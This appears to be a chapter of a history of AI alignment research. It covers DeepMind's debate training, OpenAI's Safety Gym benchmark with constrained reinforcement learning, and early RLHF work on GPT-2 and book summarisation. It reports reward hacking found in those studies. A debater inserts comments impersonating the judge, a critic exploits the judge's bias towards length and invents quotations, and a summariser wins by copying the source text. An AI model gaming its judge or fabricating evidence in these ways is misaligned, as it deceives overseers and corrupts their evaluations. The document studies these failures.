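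The difference of two percentage points at the peak was small, but a bigger one appeared afterwards. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off and stayed there. This matters because, on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

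Bob's behaviour was much less reassuring. In early runs without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, and they think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without a restriction like this. Even with the limit, he used bold type and quibbled about the wording of problems. Instructing him to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because he was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

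In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they mostly don't care what Bob does as long as Alice's first answer is right, since that is the only part they keep after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues his case whatever the facts. DeepMind's Bob has to attack correct solutions or lose, whereas neither side had to argue against the truth in the game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

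Other results bear on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, both the judge's verdicts and her solutions became more accurate. Her solutions were almost as good as those trained with the normal judge and no reply. Replying therefore helped against lies, although Alice's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He learned this only slowly, even though a separate run showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so knowing the truth was not enough to persuade this judge.

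The value of self-play is also in dispute. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts and found that improving the critic added little. The methods differ too much to say who is right.

### Parts of the proposal without a test

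None of these experiments tested the full 2018 proposal, in which debaters are trained on human verdicts or on a reward model that predicts them. Carro and colleagues used human judges but did not train their debaters, while Kenton and colleagues trained theirs on another model's verdicts. A model might judge debates in practice, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write the rules and audit the results instead of judging themselves. But a mathematics judge's weakness for capital letters is little evidence of how a person would respond to a debater that had spent months learning to persuade people.

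The debates were also short. DeepMind's had two or three turns, and a judge who sees a complete solution to a competition problem has little need for a long recursive argument. These debates therefore don't show whether trained models would learn to build obfuscated arguments, or whether the newer protocols would stop them on tasks where such arguments help a debater win.

Nearly all the questions had known answers, which was one of Irving and Askell's conditions, so we can learn little from the results about debates over what people value. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for ground truth.

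## Constrained reinforcement learning and Safety Gym

In late 2019, while Barnes and her colleagues were holding debates, other members of OpenAI's safety team were training simulated robots to cross a room without hitting anything. They were working on safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) calls the group the Safe Exploration team and thanks Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke for their work on it.

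Most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where a crash harms nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that developers would start training agents in the real world, because simulators would be too crude for tasks that involve people or very complex systems. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts learning to assemble widgets. A barrier can keep people away from the arm, but a system that works in many different places needs some other protection. The paper's examples of harm go beyond robots and include misleading answers about medical emergencies and recommendations of extremist content.

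### A fine or a limit

Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to agree on one mathematical description of the problem, and they proposed constrained reinforcement learning. It builds on the Markov decision process, the usual description of an RL problem, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and a limit $d_i$ for each of them. The problem is then to find

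$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is its average total for cost $i$. In other words, the agent should find the most rewarding policy among those that keep to every limit. The framework is older than deep learning, and Ray and colleagues cite a 1999 book on it by Eitan Altman.

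To explain its appeal, OpenAI described a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In the following version, with invented numbers, the car earns 1 per trip and can learn to behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Trips per week | Collisions per week | Score if the fine is 5 | Score if the fine is 20 | Score if the fine is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
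| Drives carefully | 60 | 1 | 55 | **40** | −20 |
| Drives fast | 100 | 5 | **75** | 0 | −300 |

The car learns whatever scores highest. It drives fast and has five collisions a week if the fine is 5, but never leaves the garage if the fine is 80. Only fines between 10 and 60 lead to careful driving, and the designer cannot work out this range in advance because it depends on how well the car will learn to drive. The range also shifts when anything else in the reward changes. If the pay per trip triples, a fine of 20 is no longer enough, since fast driving now scores 200 and careful driving 160.

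Suppose the designer instead sets a limit of one collision a week. Fast driving would break this limit, and careful driving would earn more than staying parked, whatever the size of the reward. The designer still has to choose a number, but the number refers to an outcome, and engineers in other fields already write safety requirements in this form.

A second drawback of a fixed fine is that it doesn't account for how many collisions the car has while it is learning, even if the car eventually drives carefully.

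Ray and colleagues also argued that safety requirements have a threshold beyond which lowering the cost doesn't make a system usefully safer. This is plausible for a robot that has to stay half a metre from a wall, but less so for one that might collide with people, since no collisions would be better than one a week.

### Raising the fine during training

The Lagrangian method finds the right fine during training. With a single cost, it replaces the constrained problem with

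$$\max_\theta \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\theta) - \lambda \big( J_c(\theta) - d \big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the agent's neural network and $\lambda$ is the fine per unit of cost. Training adjusts the two together. It changes $\theta$ to increase the reward minus the fines, and it changes $\lambda$ according to whether the agent is keeping to the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \eta \, (J_c - d)\big)$$

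Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the fine changes. The fine rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the example, the limit is one collision a week, $\eta$ is 1, and the car switches immediately to whichever behaviour scores best.

1. In the first week there is no fine. The car drives fast and has five collisions, four too many, so the fine rises to 4.
2. At a fine of 4, fast driving still scores best (80 against 56). The fine rises to 8.
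3. At 8, it is still ahead, by 60 to 52. The fine rises to 12.
4. At 12, careful driving wins by 48 to 40. The car now has one collision a week, and the fine stays at 12.

Nobody had to guess the fine, but the car had 15 collisions in the first three weeks, when the limit allowed three. Another problem is that a real agent changes its behaviour gradually. The fine keeps rising while the agent adjusts, so the agent becomes overcautious. The fine then falls too far, and the collisions return.

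### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented a method, CPO, designed to keep every policy within the limits, including the policies the agent uses during training. The four authors did the work at the University of California, Berkeley, where Achiam was a doctoral student, and listed Berkeley as their affiliation. Only Pieter Abbeel also listed OpenAI. CPO therefore did not come from OpenAI's safety team, though it became the starting point for the team's work on constraints.

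The obvious approach is to reject any new policy that would break a limit. But the only sure way to find out what a policy costs is to run it, and running it may do the damage. CPO estimates the cost from the behaviour of the current policy, $\pi_k$. Since the estimate is reliable only for similar policies, CPO takes small steps. Each update solves

$$\begin{aligned} \pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \;\; & \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \\ \text{subject to} \;\; & J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \\ & \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta \end{aligned}$$

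The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy does on average, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for cost. The first line therefore maximizes the improvement in reward. The second adds the estimated change in cost to the current cost and requires the sum to stay within the limit. If the current policy has a cost of 22 and the limit is 25, the next one may add up to an estimated 3. The third line limits how far the new policy's choices can differ from the old one's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

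Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one update can miss:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound shows that smaller steps reduce the worst possible violation, but it can be very loose. Take $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The cost could then exceed the limit by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so in this case the theorem rules nothing out. To bring the possible excess down to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limits, but its steps would often be too small to be practical.

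In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, CPO kept to the limits better than fixed penalties or a Lagrangian method. In his thesis, Achiam attributed this to the Lagrangian method adapting too slowly to prevent violations. Safety Gym let the team repeat the comparison on harder tasks.

### Robots, vases and gremlins

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. It is a set of simulated rooms in which a robot has to complete a task among obstacles. There are three robots:

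- Point slides around on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards.
- Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to drive straight.
- Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each robot can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals. The environments use five kinds of danger. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. Vases are light objects that it should not touch or move, and pillars are heavy objects that it cannot move. Gremlins are objects that move on their own. The fifth danger is pressing the wrong button in the button task.

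The robot earns reward for progress on the task. Separately, it incurs a cost of 1 for every time step in which it does something unsafe. Each combination of robot and task has one level without dangers, for debugging, and two with dangers, which are denser in the second. That makes 18 environments for measuring safety and nine for debugging. The simulator rearranges the room at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

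Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They recorded the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate measures safe exploration because it counts every unsafe step the robot takes while it learns. They admitted that it can hide instability, since large swings in cost can average out to the same rate as steady behaviour.

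The limit also applies to an average. A robot that spends one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard and stays safe in the other 39 has an average cost of exactly 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limits on the worst outcomes or on the cost in each state, but did not use them in the benchmark. Their abstract begins with robots that should never injure people, a much stronger requirement than any limit they tested.

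### Which methods kept to the limit

They compared five algorithms. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that ignored the costs. Another two combined PPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian fine, and the fifth was CPO. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1:

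| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

For example, if PPO ended with 125 unsafe steps per episode, 100 over the limit, then by the averages in the third column, TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty would end with about 27, just over the limit, and CPO with about 84.

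The benchmark ranks any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't, so the Lagrangian methods beat CPO despite earning less than half as much reward. This ranking makes sense if the limit is a real safety requirement, but it can favour robots that do nothing useful. With Doggo, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty nearly met the limit but earned an average reward of zero. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty earned 5% of unconstrained PPO's reward with Doggo and 57% with Point. Without the limit, both PPO and TRPO could teach Doggo to walk, so the difficulty was learning to walk and be safe at the same time. CPO did especially badly with Doggo, ending slightly further above the limit than unconstrained PPO.

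Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the result contradicted the 2017 paper. They attributed this to approximation errors in CPO, which matter more in Safety Gym because its tasks are harder than those in the earlier experiments. CPO treats the reward and the cost as changing linearly near the current policy. If the true cost curves upwards, a step that appears to stay within the limit can cross it. The Lagrangian method also uses approximations, but it responds to the cost the robot actually incurred, so the penalty keeps rising until the cost is back within the limit.

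This explanation is reasonable, but Ray and colleagues inferred it from their results and did not test it separately. They also left out a network that learned to predict failures, which Achiam and colleagues had added to CPO in 2017, and this may have hurt CPO in the comparison. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that the results were not the best each could do. Achiam later wrote that differences between methods in deep learning are often due to unreported tuning.

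None of the five algorithms could achieve what OpenAI hoped for in its announcement, a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues explained that such algorithms, which keep no memory of past experience and build no model of the world, must keep having accidents to learn about them. They considered methods with a memory or a model more promising.

In 2020, Achiam, Stooke and Abbeel followed up the result with a better way to set the penalty. They treated it as a control engineering problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. The ordinary Lagrangian penalty depends on the accumulated excess cost, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Their version also responds to the current excess and to how quickly the cost is rising. According to Achiam's thesis, this small change made training in Safety Gym much more stable.

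### Limits and human preferences

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration* is mostly about robots and algorithms, but one subsection replies to critics of constrained RL and connects it with the rest of the team's work. Ray and colleagues wrote that alignment is a central concern for advanced RL systems, "especially artificial general intelligence", and acknowledged that constraints do not obviously help with it. The boat-racing agent showed that a reward function can look right and be wrong. The same can happen with a cost function, so critics could say that constrained RL only moves the alignment problem from one to the other.

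They named several ways to learn objectives from people instead, including human preferences, iterated amplification and debate. They observed that most of this research tries to avoid writing safety rules by hand, but argued that constraints are compatible with it because the techniques that learn a reward from human data can also learn a cost.

People comparing two clips, for example, could also say which is more dangerous. The agent would then maximise the learned reward while keeping the learned cost below a limit.

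Ray and colleagues conjectured that this separation would help agents meet safety requirements more robustly and make those requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot that assembles doodads, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs. If a single reward function covers both assembly and safety, the robot may have to relearn the rule for each product.

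The Safety Gym paper ends by recommending research that combines constraints with learned objectives, which OpenAI's announcement lists among the three problems that most interested the researchers. Another was whether an agent still behaves safely when its task changes, since it may forget the old limits as it learns the new task.

This is direct evidence that at least some of the people doing safe RL saw their work as part of the same effort as debate and amplification. Amodei, who helped make the comparison, had co-written the papers on human preferences, amplification and debate. But the experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration* use no human judgments and don't test either conjecture. The passage also defends constrained RL, which Ray and colleagues would have had no reason to do if everyone who worked on alignment already considered it important.

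OpenAI also had more immediate motives. It expected that developers would one day measure the safety of their systems as routinely as their performance, and that governments might use these measurements to set standards. It thanked Askell, among others, for contributing to this part of the announcement. Measuring safety in this way requires tests with clear scores, which Safety Gym could provide, unlike the debate experiments of the time.

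### The vase that costs nothing

Safety Gym does not test whether an agent can avoid harm that nobody has specified. *Concrete Problems* proposed a vase experiment in which nobody tells the agent what to avoid, whereas in Safety Gym the designer decides in advance what counts as harm. In the harder version of the goal task, the robot incurs a cost for touching a vase. The easier version contains a single vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, so an agent that maximises reward within the limits has no reason to go around it.

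The robot doesn't have to recognise dangers either. Each of its simulated distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so it receives separate readings for vases and hazards. A robot could do perfectly in Safety Gym and still be unable to handle an unfamiliar object safely.

Learning the costs from people would help only with harms that people recognise when they see them. They would miss harms like the torque that was invisible in the clips for the human-preferences experiments. They would also need to see examples of dangerous behaviour, and in the real world, obtaining those examples is part of what safe exploration is supposed to avoid.

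A better defence of the benchmark is that it tests an ability any such system will need. If an agent can't satisfy a constraint even when the simulator reports every violation, it won't satisfy one that a network has learned from inconsistent human answers. CPO's failure is therefore informative however the constraints are eventually chosen. A good score is much less informative, because it doesn't show whether the constraints are the right ones.

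Achiam largely accepted the objection in his thesis. He wrote that Safety Gym is useful for checking a learning procedure but not for evaluating a system meant for deployment, and he called its hazards crude versions of those in robotics. He added that even the best constrained RL algorithm won't make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless somebody first assembles correct medical data and ways to measure the answers.

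But Achiam did not think researchers should give up on writing safety requirements. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers identify hazards, estimate risks, set requirements and check them throughout a system's life, using methods they learned from decades of accidents. In Achiam's experience, most AI safety researchers did not know these methods. Some who worried about alignment had decided that the old methods of specification probably wouldn't apply to AI systems, because it is hard to specify what those systems should do. Achiam rejected this view. He said few people held it outright, but milder forms were common.

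His argument is strongest where the harms are familiar. A hospital or power company already knows much of what can go wrong, so it would be wasteful to make a system learn all of that from comparisons of video clips. The argument is weaker for the systems that debate and amplification were designed for, because their actions might do harm in ways that engineers have never seen and judges would not notice.

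### Later use and replacements

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which presents a toolkit for research on self-driving cars, criticises OpenAI's code for its outdated algorithms, tightly coupled modules and reliance on an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. It also notes that the algorithms need tens of millions of interactions. That would be a serious obstacle to training real robots, which was the purpose of studying safe exploration.

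Some of the replacements build on Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023) introduces a larger benchmark based on Safety Gym, SafeRL-Kit and Spinning Up, a teaching resource on deep RL that Achiam wrote at OpenAI. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* proposes another option, safe-control-gym, for comparing reinforcement learning with control engineering methods.

Researchers adopted the environments more widely than the cost rate. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. This comparison can't distinguish an agent that learned safely from one that had thousands of accidents first. The paper adopts the average cost over training to make that distinction.

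CPO has also remained in use. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) uses it to find faults in technical systems, citing its guarantees and its advantage over fixed penalties. Wizwand's *Safety Validation on Safety Gym*, an automatically compiled leaderboard, lists results from April 2026 with cost rates of 0.085 for CPO, 0.014 for a new variant of CPO, and 0.122 for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. This reverses the order that Ray and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence against them because the leaderboard ranks methods by cost rate alone, and a robot that barely moves can have a very low cost rate.

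## Fine-tuning language models from human preferences

In September 2019, two months before Safety Gym, the team extended learning from human preferences from video games to written English. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model built to predict the next word of web pages, to write cheerful or descriptive fiction and to summarise articles. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who had written the debate paper together, were among the eight authors.

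### Why the team moved to language

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the paper, calls language "a necessary ingredient for algorithms such as amplification and debate". Both methods rely on people and models exchanging sentences, so clips of games such as Pong would not have been enough to develop either one far. The plan for debate also included a reward model that predicts people's verdicts on text, and this experiment was a chance to build something similar. Ziegler and colleagues called the work a step towards such methods, but thought language models were unlikely to be ready for the full versions.

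They also had a reason that any language researcher might share. Engineers often trained summarisers to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score based on how many words and phrases a summary has in common with a human-written one, but other researchers had found that this could make the summaries worse. The paper's conclusion gives this reason before the safety one.

Christiano's later account suggests that safety was the original motive. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that he and Alec Radford, another of the eight authors, had tried the idea on an older kind of language model in mid-2017, without promising results. He had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both schedules were about two and a half times too optimistic. Irving, who joined in mid-2017, also wanted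 to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano was defending the research when he wrote this, but the same goals had already appeared in the 2019 paper.

### Starting from GPT-2

The agents of 2017 started out moving more or less at random, but the new policy, $\pi$, started as a copy of GPT-2 and could already write fluent English. The researchers used a version with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They called the original model $\rho$ and left it unchanged. Given an opening $x$, such as an article, the policy writes a continuation $y$, such as a summary. Scoring text requires understanding it, so the reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs a score.

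People picked the best of four continuations of a text, rather than comparing two clips as they had in 2017. Reading the opening takes time, and offering four continuations gets more out of each reading. The 2017 formula carries over, with four exponentials in the denominator instead of two. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but people used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the model's writing changed.

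The most important addition was a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the trained model is to write $y$ with how likely GPT-2 was to write it, and $\beta$ sets the price of a difference. If the trained model is 20 times as likely to write a certain summary, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value for news articles, the penalty is 0.3. The researchers scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on GPT-2's own writing, so this summary has to score almost a third of a standard deviation higher to be worth the change.

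Without the penalty, the model found strings that scored well and meant nothing. One sentence about a woman's love for a man continued with "easily easily easily!" The best possible policy under the penalty shows why this stops:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes GPT-2's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the reward model mistakenly gives gibberish the highest score:

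| Continuation | Score | Probability under GPT-2 | Best policy if $\beta = 0.5$ | Best policy if $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 90% | 55% | almost 0 |
| Happy sentence | 1 | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| Gibberish | 2 | one in a billion | almost 0 | 83% |

With the larger $\beta$, the happy sentence becomes much more common, while the gibberish stays very rare because GPT-2 would hardly ever have written it. With the smaller $\beta$, the model exploits the mistake by writing the gibberish.

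The penalty therefore keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the fiction tasks, people judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the story coherent and on topic. They set a target for the average drift, and the program raised $\beta$ when the model drifted too far and lowered it when the model stayed too close. The Lagrangian penalty in Safety Gym works in much the same way.

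### Cheerful constables

In the fiction tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

The researchers first tested the method with a program in place of the labellers, as the 2017 team had done. The program had been trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. With 20,000 to 60,000 of its answers, the language model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's score.

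After training on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the model's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Another 15,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon program's score in 77% of cases, presumably because the tone of a positive product review is a poor guide to what makes a story happy.

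In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. Someone behind the counter smiles at them in all three of the trained model's published continuations, while nobody smiles in GPT-2's own versions.

### The summariser that copied

Summaries took far more labels. The researchers used posts from Reddit, a discussion site, whose authors had added their own short summaries, and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They collected 60,000 four-way choices for each, and kept collecting during training so that the reward model would see the policy's latest work. The table shows how often labellers preferred the resulting model to various alternatives, on 1,024 texts in each set:

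| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The same imitator, then trained on human choices | 80% | 74% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues found the fourth row worrying. A 2019 language model should not have beaten human-written summaries 96% of the time, and this one also lost to a rule that uses no machine learning.

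This was because the model had learned to copy. It took 98% of its sentences straight from the source on the news articles and 71% on Reddit. It had some skill at choosing what to copy. Its summaries began with the same three words as the article for 78% of the news articles, but for only 1% of those that opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the model may have learned nothing from the reward model except to copy.

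One advantage of copying is accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each set for statements that the source didn't support. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, and the original GPT-2 in 6 of each. The model trained by imitation, which paraphrased, was accurate in 8 and 19, and often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The instructions told labellers to mark down invented information but did not mention copying, so a model could satisfy them by copying sentences.

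Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summary in 97% of the Reddit cases and 89% of the news cases. The researchers read the human summaries and thought they were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspected that the labellers were taking a shortcut, since looking for copied text and choosing it let them work very quickly. The labellers were mostly freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale had little time to check their answers because the training run needed them within about half an hour, and bad labels were often discovered only after a run had finished.

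The shortcut is inferred from the labellers' choices, and those choices may have been partly right. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that the summaries people write for their own Reddit posts are often not good. Summaries are also hard to judge, even for careful people. When two of the researchers picked the best of four, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. A researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time.

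### When the judges are also the examiners

In most of the 2017 experiments, the researchers could compare human judgments with a hidden score, but no such score exists for summaries. Labellers from the same company provided the judgments used to train the model and then graded its output. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" because a model can score well on such a test by exploiting the labellers' habits. The labellers rated the summariser very highly, but the researchers called the results mixed because they had read the summaries and disagreed with those ratings.

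The researchers could overrule the labellers because each text took only a couple of minutes to read. With a 50,000-line program, perhaps nobody could. Unlike the robot hand, whose behaviour fooled people who were trying to judge it, nothing on the screen was misleading here. The problem was how people did a paid job. Irving and Askell had warned seven months earlier that some problems on the human side might stay hidden until the experiments used language, but they had mostly been thinking of bias and bad arguments, while this problem came from incentives and supervision.

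The labelling problem was also partly fixable. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a 2020 follow-up that used larger models and had people compare two summaries at a time. The team paid contractors a flat hourly rate, which removed the reward for rushing, and stayed in close contact with them. Labellers agreed with the researchers nearly as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Better management can only bring labellers up to the researchers' standard, whereas debate and amplification were meant to take them past it.

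### A reversed sign

One night during the fiction experiments, a mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward, so that the model tried to write what people would like least. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, because the model would also have earned reward for drifting away from GPT-2. But the same mistake reversed the sign of the penalty too, and the two reversals cancelled out there. In effect, training maximised

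$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

and the model looked for the worst text it could write in natural English. The researchers had told labellers to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

The labellers' judgment was not at fault. A reward model that has learned precisely what people find offensive can also be used to train a system to produce it, and further low ratings would only have made the reward model more accurate. In the 2017 Pong experiment, continued feedback could correct the agent because the program used the feedback as intended. Here it did not, so people needed a way to intervene other than by giving feedback. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers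 pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller who saw something wrong could halt the training.

### Whole books, a piece at a time

OpenAI next combined human feedback with a form of iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues, with Christiano and Leike managing the team, trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise whole novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so collecting thousands of judgments on complete books was not feasible.

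The method divides the work into levels:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarises each passage. It also sees summaries of earlier passages, so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. This repeats, usually twice more, until one summary covers the book.

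At every level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on both. A single judgment took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

Wu and colleagues called this a specific instance of iterated amplification. It was a much more realistic test than the toy tasks of 2018, in which a short program took the place of the human expert. Real people now supervised a task with no answer key, and at the higher levels they relied on a model's summaries to do so.

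For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Several parts of amplification were missing. A program split up the task, as in 2018, and the model did not learn to do the whole task in one go, as $X$ does in amplification. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so it had to work through the whole tree for every new book.

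As a further simplification, the researchers had labellers at higher levels compare a summary with the summaries below it, without consulting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model, working from too little of the scene, summarised this as a marriage proposal. A labeller one level up would have had to reward a summary that repeated the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge each summary against the book, with the lower summaries as an aid, but this would have required models that could read more text and made the labellers' work harder.

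Errors therefore accumulated. If each of four levels kept 90% of what mattered, the final summary would keep about 66%. Complete summaries did get lower ratings than the work at any single level. The experiment also gave no evidence that training at the higher levels helped. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and one step of combining their summaries did as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last of the whole-tree models was worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. Still, the model learned to combine summaries from very little practice, which is encouraging.

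The work on summarizing books also gave some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about a bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole picture. If two characters slowly come to resent each other through small details scattered over 300 pages, each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary. The final summary would then miss the resentment, even if every earlier summary were good. Wu and colleagues raised this case themselves. They thought a model that learned how to split up a book might do better than a fixed rule, but that some of the problem might remain.

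### Did human feedback speed up AI?

By the time the book paper came out, other people at OpenAI were using human feedback to train models for products. The technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Some people concerned about AI risk came to think the safety team had done harm by making language models more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous systems closer.

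Christiano answered them in January 2023. He wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. Amplification and debate both require a model to learn from such judgments. He worked on RLHF, a simpler method, so that people could go on to build those two and could see RLHF's failures for themselves. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" while arguing that developers should disclose more about how they use it.

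He did not think it had sped up AI by much. He thought that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to them. He guessed that all his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT caught on because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Once they agreed on what counted as AI investment, their views were closer than they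 had seemed. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the reader thought eight to sixteen.

Whether OpenAI could have built a successful chatbot without human feedback remained in dispute. The reader later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had behaved badly in public and had apparently been trained without human feedback. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly on examples. Both were guessing about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

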